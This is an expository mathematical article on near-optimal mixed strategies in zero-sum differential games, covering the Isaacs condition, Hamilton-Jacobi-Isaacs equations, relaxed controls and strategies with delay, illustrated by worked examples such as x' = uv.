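# Near-optimal mixed strategies in two-player zero-sum differential games: from value functions to usable strategies

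## What is a zero-sum differential game, and when must a player randomise?

A zero-sum differential game models a conflict in which two players continuously steer the same system, whose motion follows a differential equation, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The classic case is a chase, in which a pursuer wants to shorten the time until capture and an evader wants to lengthen it. Rufus Isaacs coined the term in the early 1950s while working on such problems. Bernhard (2015) recounts in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that the field largely ignored this work until Isaacs published a book on it in 1965.

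In many of these games, each player has a fixed rule that would lose nothing if the opponent knew it. In others, a player does worse than necessary if the opponent can predict the next move, so one or both players have to choose their actions at random. Mathematicians know a good deal about the value of such a game, because the value solves a partial differential equation, but working out how a player should draw the next action is harder. Xu, Xi and He (2023), in *Optimal Mixed Strategy for Zero-Sum Differential Games*, observe that existing research mainly characterises the value, and they describe computing optimal randomised strategies as an open problem.

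### The ingredients

The state x(t) is a list of numbers, for example the positions and speeds of two vehicles. At each time t player 1 picks a control u(t) from a set U and player 2 picks a control v(t) from a set V. The state then moves according to

x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t)), starting from a given x(0),

and at the final time T player 1 pays player 2 the amount

J = ∫₀ᵀ L(x(t), u(t), v(t)) dt + g(x(T)).

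The running cost L accumulates during the game, and the terminal cost g depends only on the final state. Player 1 tries to minimise J and player 2 tries to maximise it. Theorists often leave out the running cost because a standard trick makes it part of the terminal cost. Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton (2012), in *A strategy-based proof of the existence of the value*, add a coordinate y to the state, which grows at the rate L, and use g(x) + y as the terminal cost.

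Both players always see the state, but normally neither sees the control that the other is choosing at that instant. A pure strategy is a rule that maps the available information to an action, such as "play −1 whenever x is positive". A mixed strategy instead maps it to a probability distribution, from which the player draws an action. The opponent may know the rule and even the probabilities, but not the outcome of the draw.

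### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

The case for randomising already appears in a game with no dynamics at all. In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. If the sides match, player 1 pays player 2 one unit, and if they differ, player 2 pays player 1 one unit. Write P(u,v) for what player 1 pays. If player 1 has to choose first and player 2 may look, player 2 matches and wins 1. If player 1 may look instead, player 2 loses 1. In symbols,

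min_u max_v P(u,v) = 1 and max_v min_u P(u,v) = −1,

where the player on the left commits first and the player on the right answers. These are the upper and the lower value of the one-shot game, and the gap between them measures what a look at the other coin is worth. When nobody can look, no pair of pure choices is stable, because one of the two players always wishes to have shown the other side.

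The gap closes if both players choose by tossing a fair coin. The calculation follows Bardi (2023), *Notes of the course "Differential Equations"*, with the players' roles exchanged because Bardi's first player maximises. If player 2 shows heads with probability q, the expected payment is 2q − 1 when player 1 shows heads and 1 − 2q when player 1 shows tails, so the most player 2 can guarantee is −|2q − 1|. This is largest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0. By symmetry, player 1 can keep the expected payment from exceeding 0 by also tossing a fair coin.

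John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game behaves this way. If player 1 draws u from a distribution μ and player 2 independently draws v from a distribution ν, then

min_μ max_ν E[P(u,v)] = max_ν min_μ E[P(u,v)].

The common number is the value of the game in mixed strategies. Distributions that attain it form a saddle point, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Any optimal strategy of one player forms a saddle point with any optimal strategy of the other, and the payoff is always the same (*Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, 2026). The players therefore need not agree beforehand on which saddle point to play.

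The theorem works for mixed strategies because two probability distributions can be averaged, unlike heads and tails, and because the expected payment is linear in each player's distribution separately. Bardi derives the result from these two facts and extends it from finite sets of actions to compact ones (closed and bounded sets, such as an interval with its endpoints) with a continuous payoff. Linearity also makes it enough to test a mixed strategy against every pure reply, since an average of replies cannot beat the best of them.

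### Upper value, lower value and the Isaacs condition

In a differential game the question of who can see whose action comes up at every instant. The upper value V⁺(t,x) is the outcome, from state x at time t, when player 2 can answer player 1's current action. The lower value V⁻(t,x) is the outcome when player 1 can answer player 2's. To make this precise, theorists let the better-informed player choose a reply rule, which converts the opponent's control path into a path of one's own. The reply at time s may use the opponent's path up to time s and nothing later. With β for a reply rule of player 2 and α for one of player 1,

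V⁺(t,x) = sup_β inf_u J(u, β[u]) and V⁻(t,x) = inf_α sup_v J(α[v], v).

Choosing the rule first does not put a player at a disadvantage, because the rule already specifies a response to everything the opponent might do. Neither arrangement is realistic, and Bardi treats the two numbers as lower and upper bounds on any more realistic notion of value.

Each of the two values satisfies a partial differential equation, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Over a brief interval of length δ the upper value should satisfy

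V⁺(t,x) ≈ min_u max_v [ δ L(x,u,v) + V⁺(t + δ, x + δ f(x,u,v)) ],

since the players pay the running cost for a moment and then face the same game from a slightly different state. Expand the last term to first order in δ, subtract V⁺(t,x) from both sides, divide by δ and let δ shrink. The result is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs (HJI) equation

∂V⁺/∂t + H⁺(x, ∇V⁺) = 0, with V⁺(T,x) = g(x),

where

H⁺(x,p) = min_u max_v [ p·f(x,u,v) + L(x,u,v) ].

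The gradient ∇V⁺, which takes the place of p, gives the rates at which V⁺ changes with each component of the state. The bracket is the payoff of an instantaneous game at the state x. It is the rate at which player 2 gains when the players choose u and v, including both the running cost and the change in V⁺ as the state moves. The lower value solves the same equation with H⁻(x,p) = max_v min_u [ p·f(x,u,v) + L(x,u,v) ] in place of H⁺.

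The derivation assumed that the value has a gradient everywhere, but value functions often have kinks. In the early 1980s, Michael Crandall and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the viscosity solution, a generalised solution that needs no derivative at a kink. Its definition uses smooth functions φ that touch the value function V at a point. Wherever φ touches V from above, ∂φ/∂t + H(x,∇φ) must be at least 0, and wherever φ touches V from below, it must be at most 0. Where V is smooth, these two conditions together give back the original equation. Bardi assumes compact control sets and functions f, L and g that are bounded and do not change abruptly with x. Under those assumptions, the upper and lower values are each the only bounded continuous viscosity solution of their respective equations.

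Everything now turns on whether the two equations are the same. The Isaacs condition is the requirement that

H⁺(x,p) = H⁻(x,p) for every state x and every vector p,

so that the order of minimum and maximum makes no difference in any instantaneous game. Maldonado López and Oliu-Barton put it in game terms: each of these one-shot games, which they call local games, has a value in pure actions. If the condition holds, both values solve one equation with one solution, and so V⁺ = V⁻. A view of the opponent's current action is then worth nothing, and the players have no need to hide it.

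If the condition fails, the players can randomise in the instantaneous game. By the minimax theorem the order of minimum and maximum then ceases to matter, and the common value is the mixed Hamiltonian

H(x,p) = min_μ max_ν E[ p·f(x,u,v) + L(x,u,v) ],

which always lies between H⁻ and H⁺. Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2011), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, proved for games with a terminal cost only that the HJI equation with this Hamiltonian characterises the value of the differential game in mixed strategies. (Their player 1 maximises, so their minimum and maximum stand the other way round.)

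### A worked example: x' = uv

Fleming and Hernández–Hernández (2017), in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*, illustrate the failure with about the simplest dynamics possible. The state is a single number, each player has only the controls −1 and 1, and

x' = uv.

The state moves right at unit speed while the two controls agree and left at the same speed while they differ, so the game is a continuous-time version of matching pennies. The payoff is x(T)², so player 1 wants the state to finish near zero and player 2 wants it to finish far from it. The game starts at x(0) = 1 and ends at T = 1.

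If player 2 can see u, the choice v = u pushes the state steadily to the right. It ends at 2, and the upper value is 4. If player 1 can see v, the choice u = −v brings the state down to 0, and the lower value is 0. Starting from an arbitrary time and state, the same reasoning gives

V⁺(t,x) = (|x| + T − t)² and V⁻(t,x) = (max{|x| − (T − t), 0})².

The Hamiltonians are consistent with this. There is no running cost, so the instantaneous payoff is p·uv, which gives H⁺ = |p| and H⁻ = −|p|. The article prints H⁺ = 0, which is a mistake because for any u, player 2 can choose v so that p·uv = |p|. The mixed Hamiltonian is 0 because p·uv is the payoff in matching pennies with stakes p.

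The upper value also illustrates the viscosity test. V⁺ has a kink at x = 0, where its slope jumps from −2(T − t) to 2(T − t). No smooth function can touch V⁺ from above at this kink. A smooth function φ that touches it from below has time derivative −2(T − t) and a slope p between those two slopes, so ∂φ/∂t + |p| is at most 0, as required.

Now suppose that neither player can see the other's current action. We divide the time from 0 to T into intervals of length δ, called the commitment interval. At the start of each interval, both players observe x, draw their controls simultaneously and hold them until the interval ends. This splits the game into a sequence of one-shot games, called stage games, which the players can solve backwards from the end. The payoff of each stage game is the running cost over one interval plus the value at the next grid time. In the last interval, the payoffs are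 as follows.

| | v = 1 | v = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | (x + δ)² | (x − δ)² |
| u = −1 | (x − δ)² | (x + δ)² |

Let player 2 choose v = 1 with probability q. The expected payoff is

x² + δ² + 2xδ(2q − 1) against u = 1, and x² + δ² − 2xδ(2q − 1) against u = −1.

Player 2 can therefore guarantee x² + δ² − 2|x|δ|2q − 1|, which is largest at q = 1/2. By the same argument, player 1 should also choose each action with probability 1/2, and the value of the stage game is x² + δ². If x = 0, all four entries are equal and any choice is optimal.

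The remaining intervals follow by induction. Suppose that the value with k intervals left is x² + kδ². One interval earlier, the table has the same four entries, each with kδ² added. A constant changes nothing about how to play, so both players toss fair coins again, and the value is x² + (k + 1)δ². There are T/δ intervals in all, and the value at the start is

x(0)² + (T/δ)·δ² = x(0)² + δT.

For x(0) = 1 and T = 1, this is 1.1 at δ = 0.1 and 1.01 at δ = 0.01, and it tends to 1 as δ goes to zero. The HJI equation with the mixed Hamiltonian gives the same limit. With H = 0, it reduces to ∂V/∂t = 0, so V stays equal to its terminal value x².

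The small surplus δT is the variance of a random walk. If either player tosses a fair coin, the product uv is also a fair coin toss, whatever the other player does, so the state performs a random walk. The expected square of its final position is the square of the starting point plus the variance of the walk. With δ = 0.01 there are a hundred steps of size 0.01, whose variances add up to 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.1, so in a single play x(1) usually lands fairly near 1. In a static game, as Fleming and Hernández–Hernández remark, a player has to repeat the game many times before the average payoff settles at the mixed value, whereas here one play already contains a hundred rounds.

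A predictable player does worse than one who randomises. If player 1 follows any pure rule that player 2 knows, player 2 can compute each u in advance and drive the payoff up to 4. If player 2 is the predictable one, the payoff falls to 0. The result of a coin flip stays secret only until the state begins to move, because the direction of motion reveals uv, and a player who knows one factor can infer the other. This does no harm as long as the opponent cannot react before the next draw.

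### Sometimes only one player needs the coin

Both players randomise in x' = uv, but that is a feature of the example. Consider

x' = (u − v)²,

with both controls anywhere in the interval from −1 to 1 and with payoff x(T). Player 1 wants to keep u close to v, and player 2 wants to keep v away from u. If player 2 can see u, the best reply is the endpoint farther from u, which moves the state at speed (1 + |u|)². Player 1 does best with u = 0 and concedes speed 1, so the upper value is x(0) + T. If player 1 can see v, copying it stops the state altogether, and the lower value is x(0).

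When neither can see the other, let player 2 play 1 or −1 with equal chance. The expected speed is

½(u − 1)² + ½(u + 1)² = u² + 1,

which is at least 1 whatever player 1 does. Player 1, for their part, can play u = 0 every time, with no randomising, and the speed v² is then at most 1. The mixed value is x(0) + T, the same as the upper value, and it does not depend on the length of the commitment interval. Player 1 has nothing to hide, since player 2 could not exploit a view of u = 0. Player 2 has everything to hide. If the payoff were −x(T), the roles would swap, with player 1 tossing the coin and player 2 sitting at zero.

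Whether a player needs to randomise can depend on which controls are available. Bardi works through a version due to Leonard Berkovitz in which both players have only the controls 0 and 1. With payoff x(T), the lower value is x(0) and the upper value is x(0) + T. The mixed value is halfway between them, and both players achieve it by tossing fair coins. If both players can instead use any control from 0 to 1, player 1 can play u = 1/2, which keeps the speed to at most 1/4, whereas tossing a coin between 0 and 1 allows an average speed of 1/2. When a player is minimising a payoff that is convex in their own control (curved upwards, as a square is), the action halfway between two others is at least as good as an even random mixture of them.

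### Three reasons to randomise

The failure of the Isaacs condition is the most basic reason, since it creates a need for randomising that persists however fast the players can act. It requires some interaction between the two controls, like the product uv or the cross term in (u − v)². Suppose instead that the dynamics and the running cost are separable, meaning that

f(x,u,v) = f₁(x,u) + f₂(x,v) and L(x,u,v) = L₁(x,u) + L₂(x,v).

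The instantaneous payoff then splits into a part that only player 1 influences and a part that only player 2 influences. Player 1 minimises the first and player 2 maximises the second, so the order in which they choose does not matter and the Isaacs condition holds. Most textbook pursuit games have this form, because each player's controls move only that player and the payoff is the time until capture. Bernhard notes that such games satisfy the condition automatically. Neither player needs to randomise in these games if time is continuous and both players observe the state.

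Actions that last for a finite time can also force a player to randomise, even when the Isaacs condition holds. Take the separable dynamics x' = u + v with controls −1 and 1 and payoff x(T)². The instantaneous payoff is p(u + v), and both Hamiltonians are 0, so the condition holds. Suppose the players hold their controls for a time δ and the last interval begins at x = 0. The payoff is then 4δ² if the controls agree and 0 if they differ, which is matching pennies again, with value 2δ². The players have to randomise in that interval whenever |x| is less than δ, and a pure choice suffices everywhere else. Both the stakes and this region shrink to zero as δ does, but δ stays above zero for a controller with a real reaction time. Xu and colleagues call this holding time the commitment delay and point to physical and computational limits on how fast a player can respond. They also object that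 theories in which the delay must tend to zero lead to controls that switch infinitely fast, which no robot can carry out.

Finally, a player may randomise because information is private or late. Li and Li (2015), in *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition*, study games in which chance selects a payoff function at the start and each player learns only part of the selection. Each player sees the other's controls, so the players randomise to avoid revealing everything they know. They can have this reason to randomise even when the Isaacs condition holds. Delayed information can have a similar effect. A bomber whose bomb takes time to fall must aim at where a ship will be, so the ship's captain has good reason to make that position hard to guess. Ignorance that both players share also changes the form of the Isaacs condition that must be checked. In *A Differential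 Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025), the players know only a probability distribution for the initial state. Each must choose one action for all the states that are still possible, so the minimum and maximum must commute for the payoff averaged over those states.

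## What does it mean to randomise in continuous time?

On a time grid, each player of x' = uv made one decision per interval by tossing a coin. In continuous time there is no next decision to randomise. In a finite game, a player using a mixed strategy needs to randomise only once, before play starts, by drawing a complete pure strategy from a probability distribution over all of them. This standard definition breaks down when there is a continuum of possible observations, even in games without differential equations.

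### Why a player cannot simply draw a whole strategy

Suppose that a player observes a number x between 0 and 1 and then picks an action between 0 and 1. A pure strategy is a Borel function f that gives an action f(x) for every observation x. Borel functions include practically any rule that one could write down. To draw f at random, one needs a measurable structure, which specifies which sets of functions have a probability. This structure must also make f(x) measurable as a function of f and x together, since otherwise the expected payoff may be undefined.

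Robert Aumann announced in *Spaces of measurable transformations* (1960), and proved a year later in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces*, that no measurable structure on the set of all Borel functions does this. Even the largest structure, in which every set of functions is measurable, fails.

The proof already works for functions that take only the values 0 and 1. Each such function f corresponds to the set of observations x at which f(x) = 1. These sets are the Borel sets, which one can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Some Borel sets need more steps than others, and no single bound on the number of steps covers them all, even if the bound may be countably infinite. If f(x) were measurable in f and x together, one could build the set of all pairs (f,x) with f(x) = 1 in some fixed number of steps from rectangles, each of which pairs a set of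 functions with an interval of observations. For a fixed f, each rectangle leaves either its interval or nothing, so the same steps build the set belonging to f. But f could stand for any Borel set, so one bound would cover them all, which is impossible.

It can still be possible to define a distribution over a smaller class of functions. Aumann showed that this is possible exactly when a single bound on complexity holds for every function in the class, as it does for the continuous functions. Continuous rules are not enough for most games, since even "play −1 whenever x is positive, and 1 otherwise" has a jump. Xu and colleagues say the difficulty with this approach is choosing a suitable class.

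Another way around the problem is to ignore some differences between functions. *Mixing on function spaces* (1995) treats two functions as close if they differ noticeably only on a small set of observations. Drawing a whole function is then equivalent to drawing an action separately after each observation. This requires a fixed measure of which sets of observations are small. In a differential game, the opponent also influences the state and may be able to steer it into a set that the measure counts as small.

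Aumann's own remedy was to define a mixed strategy as a random variable instead of a distribution over functions. This definition comes from the work on infinite games that led to the 1964 chapter *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games*. The player privately draws a number ω uniformly between 0 and 1, then takes the action m(ω,x) after observing x. The function m only has to be jointly measurable in ω and x. Each value of ω still gives a pure strategy, but there is no need to assign probabilities to sets of strategies, and the expected payoff is an ordinary integral over ω.

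A single number ω is enough to randomise every action in a long game, because its binary digits behave like independent fair coin tosses. The first digit can decide the first action, the second digit the second action, and so on. So it makes little difference whether a player draws everything at the outset or tosses a new coin at each move. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods produce the same distribution of play in finite games, provided the player never forgets anything. Buckdahn and colleagues describe their definition of mixed strategies as an extension of Kuhn's theorem to differential games.

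### A fresh coin at every instant

The instants of an interval do not come one after another, as the digits of ω do. If player 1 tossed an independent coin at every instant, the path u(s) would jump so erratically that the integral of u(s)v(s), which gives the displacement of the state, would have no ordinary meaning. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández acknowledge that continuous sampling is hard to formulate precisely and use grids instead. There is also a strategic difficulty, which Xu, Xi and He (2026) call instantaneous randomisation in *Near-Optimal Mixed Strategy for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*. If both players can revise their draws at the same instant, a draw does not commit either player to anything.

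Refining the time grid shows what continuous sampling would have to look like. In the running example, the state's random walk has variance δT and standard deviation √(δT). For T = 1, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 at δ = 0.01 to 0.01 at δ = 0.0001, and it vanishes as δ goes to zero. In the limit, the coin affects the state only through its average. Brownian motion stays random in continuous time because it moves about √δ in time δ, whereas a player with bounded speed can move only a distance proportional to δ, which is too little for the randomness to persist in the limit.

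The same happens with general dynamics. Let the players keep their distributions μ and ν fixed over a short interval, draw m independent pairs of actions, and hold each pair for an equal share of the interval. Write f̄(x,μ,ν) for the expected velocity E[f(x,u,v)]. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández compare it with the average velocity that the draws actually produce, and the difference is

K = (1/m) Σₖ f(x,uₖ,vₖ) − f̄(x,μ,ν).

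K has mean zero and a variance of at most C²/m for some constant C, so its expected size is at most C/√m. Four times as many draws halve this bound. (The movement of x within the interval causes a further error, proportional to the interval's length.)

What survives is the average velocity, which can differ from the velocity under the average action. In x' = (u − v)², player 2's fair coin between −1 and 1 has average action 0. If player 1 plays u = 0, the steady action v = 0 leaves the state where it is, whereas the coin moves it at speed 1. Expanding the square gives

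E[(u − v)²] = E[u²] − 2E[u]E[v] + E[v²],

so here the expected velocity depends on each player's distribution only through the mean and the mean square. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández point out that something similar holds whenever the dynamics and the running cost are polynomials in the controls. A few averages of powers, called moments, can then replace a whole distribution.

### Making the distribution itself the control

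If only the average reaches the state, one can leave out the draws altogether. A relaxed control assigns to each time s a probability distribution μₛ over actions, and the state follows

x' = f̄(x, μₛ, νₛ).

L. C. Young developed relaxed controls for problems with a single decision-maker. *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing* (Sîrbu, 2014) traces their first use in games to 1970. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández call the averaged game the Law of Large Numbers game. This game is random only if the system itself is noisy.

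For x' = uv, let a and b be the means of the two players' distributions. The averaged dynamics are x' = ab, so either player can keep x constant by choosing mean 0. Starting from x(0) = 1, the payoff is then 1, without the surplus δT that appears when the game is played on a grid. By the minimax theorem, the averaged game also satisfies the Isaacs condition, so a player loses nothing if the opponent sees the current distribution.

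This convenience depends on the assumption, built into f̄, that the two players' actions are independent. A relaxed control records only the proportions in which a player uses the actions, not how the player produces them. Player 1 could alternate deterministically between 1 and −1 on a very fine time grid, and the relaxed control would again be half and half. But a player 2 who knew the pattern would copy it and drive the state to 2. Players randomise to keep their actions secret, and the averaged equation already assumes this secrecy.

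Sîrbu applies the same idea to games with random noise in the dynamics. Each player chooses a distribution based on the state's past and keeps it until a stopping rule, which also depends only on that past, triggers a new choice. Until then, the player supposedly samples from it afresh at every instant. The definition fixes the probability law of the state's path without constructing these samples. It requires the path's drift and noise variance at each moment to equal their averages over the two players' distributions. Without noise the path becomes deterministic, as in the Law of Large Numbers game. Sîrbu calls this "a very particular and extreme form of mixing".

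### Drawing an action and keeping it

The other line of work keeps real actions and makes the players commit to them. It needs strategies that can respond to the opponent, but not instantly, and this restriction is needed even when the players don't randomise.

The reply rules used to define the upper and lower values are called nonanticipative because they never use the opponent's future actions. Such a rule produces a play when paired with a control path, but two such rules paired with each other may not. In x' = uv, suppose player 1 uses the rule α[v] = −v and player 2 uses β[u] = u, the best replies from the previous section. Both rules are nonanticipative, but a play would have to satisfy both u = −v and v = u, hence u = −u, which is impossible because the controls take only the values −1 and 1.

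Some pairs of nonanticipative strategies without delay allow more than one play. Take x' = u + v with x(0) = 1, T = 1 and payoff x(T)², where u and v each take the value −1 or 1, and let each player copy the other's current control. If both play 1 throughout, the state ends at 3 and the payoff is 9. If both play −1 throughout, the state ends at −1 and the payoff is 1. Both plays are consistent with the strategies, as are many others. Because such a pair doesn't determine a single payoff, the expected payoff is undefined when the players randomise over these strategies. For this reason Buckdahn and colleagues reject nonanticipative strategies without delay as a basis for mixed strategies.

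A delay repairs this. A reply rule β is a nonanticipative strategy with delay if there is a grid t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = T such that, for every k,

if u = u′ on [t₀, tₖ₋₁], then β[u] = β[u′] on [t₀, tₖ].

Player 2's actions during an interval depend only on what Player 1 did before that interval began. Player 1's rules α satisfy the same condition with the roles exchanged.

If both players use such strategies on the same grid, their actions are determined one interval at a time. Each rule gives a definite action in the first interval without any input, since nothing has happened yet. Those two actions determine the actions in the second interval, and so on to the end. The two rules that had no play in x' = uv now produce one if both players start with 1 and then apply their rules to the opponent's previous action.

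| Interval | u = −(previous v) | v = previous u | uv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The fifth interval repeats the first. The state moves from 1 to 1 + δ and back, and after an even number of intervals the payoff is 1.

Xu and colleagues note in *Optimal Mixed Strategy for Zero-Sum Differential Games* that one delay is enough to determine the play. But it is not enough to make the game fair. If only player 1 has a delay, player 2 still sees every action as player 1 takes it. When player 1 starts with 1 and switches to −1 in the next interval, player 2 copies both actions at once, so uv equals 1 throughout and the payoff is 4, the upper value.

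The delay prevents a player from seeing the opponent's current action, but the player may still be able to predict it, so both players also need private random numbers. Buckdahn and colleagues give each player a new number for every interval, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of all the others. In each interval, a player may use both players' earlier numbers but only their own new one. One uniform number can generate any distribution over the available actions. For example, to play 1 with probability 0.3, a player chooses 1 if the number is below 0.3. Given the past, the two players' choices are independent.

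Buckdahn and colleagues impose the delay condition separately for each outcome of these random numbers, with a grid time that may itself be random, because two random controls may agree up to the third grid time for some draws and up to the tenth for others. Each pair of strategies then determines one pair of random controls and hence an expected payoff. In each interval, the players of Buckdahn and colleagues may commit to a whole path of actions, whereas Fleming and Hernández–Hernández have players hold a single action constant, which engineers call a zero-order hold.

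In Xu and colleagues' 2026 version, a player's distribution depends only on the state at the current grid time. This is easier to program than a rule that responds to the opponent's entire past. They assume that both players act on the same grid and leave the case of different grids to future research.

### What each definition asks of the players

The two approaches differ in what the opponent can observe and in what a machine would have to do. In some theories of committed draws, δ shrinks to zero, while in others it stays fixed.

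| | Relaxed controls | Committed draws, δ → 0 | Committed draws, δ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the player chooses | a distribution at every instant | a distribution at each grid time, then one draw | a distribution at each grid time, then one draw |
| What the opponent can observe | past distributions or the state, but no individual draws | actions from earlier intervals | earlier actions, or only the state |
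| Effect of the draws on the state | only through their average | randomness that fades as δ shrinks | randomness that remains |
| Can a machine run it? | only approximately, by fast switching | on each grid, but not in the limit | yes, if δ is long enough for the hardware |

The choice hardly affects the value of the game. Buckdahn and colleagues observe that players who used distributions as their controls (relaxed controls) would reach the same value as the players in their model do in the limit of fine grids. But the choice matters a good deal for building a controller. If a motor can only run forwards or backwards, it has to approximate a half-forwards, half-backwards relaxed control by switching between the two, and the approximation improves as the switching gets faster.

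Control theorists call this chattering, and it occurs even without an opponent. Suppose a single player with x' = u and controls −1 and 1 starts at 0 and wants to keep the average of x² small. If the player alternates controls every δ units of time, the state rises to δ and falls back to 0, and the average of x² is δ²/3. Halving δ always lowers the average, but no control path makes it zero, because the state is always moving. The relaxed control with equal weights on −1 and 1 does make it zero. A fixed pattern is good enough here because nobody is trying to predict it. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández remark that control theorists traditionally describe chattering by fixed patterns of this kind, with no random draws.

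In a game, a player has to switch actions both quickly and at random. If player 1 chooses an action in x' = uv by tossing a fair coin at each grid time, the action changes at about half of the grid times. The table shows the results for x(0) = 1 and T = 1.

| δ | Standard deviation of x(1) | Expected payoff minus 1 | Expected number of changes in u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 49.5 |
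| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4,999.5 |

The amount by which the payoff exceeds 1 is a loss for player 1, and cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many switches. Player 1 would have to switch infinitely often to remove it entirely, which is what Xu and colleagues object to.

The objection is less serious than it sounds if a player can accept a small loss. If player 1 accepts a payoff of 1.01, a hundred draws are enough, and nothing has to switch infinitely fast. The limit is more misleading when the hardware sets δ. If both players can act only ten times during the game, its value is 1.1, not the limiting value of 1. Xu and colleagues therefore keep δ fixed and carry the remaining randomness through the calculation, using a surrogate game in which the players choose means and variances.

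## What has been proved about the value in mixed strategies?

Most of the theory lets the commitment interval δ shrink to zero instead of fixing it. Mathematicians have done this with several models of randomising, and all of them lead to the same equation for the value. The proofs are less helpful to someone who has to play the game, because most of them show only that good strategies exist. (Buckdahn and colleagues and Sîrbu let player 1 maximise, so the formulas below exchange the players' roles.)

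### The equation

Written out as an integral over the two players' distributions, the mixed Hamiltonian is

H(x,p) = min_μ max_ν ∫∫ [ p·f(x,u,v) + L(x,u,v) ] μ(du) ν(dv).

With finitely many actions the double integral is a sum, and H(x,p) is the value of an ordinary matrix game whose entries change with x and p. The HJI equation for the value in mixed strategies is then

∂V/∂t + H(x,∇V) = 0, with V(T,x) = g(x).

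In the running example x' = uv with payoff x(T)², H(x,p) is 0 for every p. Therefore V(t,x) = x² solves the equation, and the value at the start is x(0)².

The value on a grid was x² + δ(T − t), which does not solve the equation. Its time derivative is −δ, so the left-hand side is −δ instead of 0. Only the limit of these values as δ goes to 0 solves the equation.

The Hamiltonian can be nonzero, as in the game x' = (u − v)². The expected speed under optimal play is 1 whichever player wants the state to move fast, so H(x,p) = p for every p. With payoff x(T), the solution is V(t,x) = x + T − t, because V_t = −1 and H(x,V_x) = 1 sum to zero.

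### Deterministic games

Buckdahn and colleagues assume, in their theorem on deterministic games with only a terminal cost, that the control sets are compact, f is bounded and continuous, and g is bounded. They also assume that f and g are Lipschitz in x, meaning that each changes by at most a constant times the change in x. The payoff x² is unbounded, but a state that starts at 1 and moves at unit speed for one unit of time stays between 0 and 2. One can therefore change x² outside that range to meet the assumptions without affecting the game.

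The players use nonanticipative strategies with delay along a common grid Π and draw private random numbers for each interval. Let V⁺_Π be the outcome when player 1 announces a strategy first and player 2 chooses the best reply, and let V⁻_Π be the outcome when player 2 announces first. An announcement reveals the probabilities but not the draws. As the longest interval of Π shrinks to zero, V⁺_Π and V⁻_Π converge uniformly on every bounded region to the same function V, which is the only bounded continuous viscosity solution of the HJI equation.

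The proof starts with dynamic programming on a fixed grid. For every later grid time tₖ,

V⁺_Π(t,x) = inf_α sup_β E[ V⁺_Π(tₖ, X(tₖ)) ],

where α and β are the strategies of players 1 and 2 up to time tₖ, and X is the resulting state. To prove this, one has to join a good strategy for the time before tₖ to a good strategy for the time after it. The state at tₖ could be anywhere, so Buckdahn and colleagues cut the state space into small cells and pick one point in each. For each of these points they choose a nearly optimal continuation, which player 1 then uses whenever the state lands in that cell. The Lipschitz conditions keep the resulting loss proportional to the size of the cells.

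The players remember their earlier random numbers, so the value might depend on them. Buckdahn and colleagues rule this out by showing that the value stays the same when those numbers are transformed in many different ways. A random quantity unchanged by all these transformations must be constant.

The values on all grids have the same Lipschitz constant in t and x. By a standard compactness theorem, every sequence of ever finer grids therefore has a subsequence along which the values converge.

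It remains to check that any such limit V solves the equation in the viscosity sense. Suppose that a smooth function φ touches V from above at (t,x), and look ahead by a short time h that still contains many grid intervals. Let μ* be an optimal distribution for player 1 in the instantaneous game with p = ∇φ(t,x). If player 1 draws afresh from μ* in every interval, each draw is independent of player 2's current action. Whatever player 2 does, the expected rise in φ is then at most

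h · ( ∂φ/∂t + H(x,∇φ) )

plus small errors. By dynamic programming, player 2 also has a reply that keeps the expected rise from being negative, again up to small errors. So the expression in brackets cannot be negative once the errors vanish.

One error comes from using the grid value in place of V, and a fine enough grid keeps it below h². The other comes from the state moving during the time h, and equals h times a quantity that tends to zero with h. Both errors, divided by h, therefore tend to zero as h does. If φ touches V from below, player 2 draws from an optimal distribution ν* instead, and the same reasoning gives the opposite inequality.

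The last step is uniqueness. The Hamiltonian satisfies

|H(x,p) − H(x′,p)| ≤ C |p| |x − x′|

for some constant C, which is enough for the equation to have only one bounded continuous viscosity solution. Every convergent subsequence of V⁺_Π or V⁻_Π therefore has the same limit, and so the full sequences converge to it.

For every grid and every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that keeps the expected payoff below V⁺_Π + ε against every opponent on the same grid. On a fine enough grid, V⁺_Π is close to V. But the strategy's existence follows from the definition of an infimum, which doesn't show how to find it. The compactness argument also gives no convergence rate, so a player cannot tell from it how fine the grid has to be. The only explicit distribution in the proof, μ*, is optimal for the gradient of a test function at a single point, not for V throughout the game.

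Players in this model can switch actions within an interval, although the delay stops them from reacting to each other until it ends. Each player commits to a whole path of actions for the interval. In the running example, player 1 has an explicit near-optimal strategy, which is to divide every interval into m equal parts and toss a separate coin for each. Player 2 cannot react before the interval ends, so the expected payoff is at most x(0)² + δT/m. By choosing a large m, player 1 can get as close to x(0)² as desired without making the grid finer.

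### An opponent with a finer grid

The theorem depends on both players using the same grid. Suppose that in the running example, with x(0) = 1 and T = 1, player 1 tosses a coin every 0.01 units of time and holds the result until the next toss, while player 2 can act every 0.0001. After the first hundredth of each interval, player 2 has seen which way the state moved, so player 2 can infer u and copy it for the rest of the interval. The state ends near 1.99, and the expected payoff is about 3.96, almost the upper value of 4, even though player 1's coins are fair and private.

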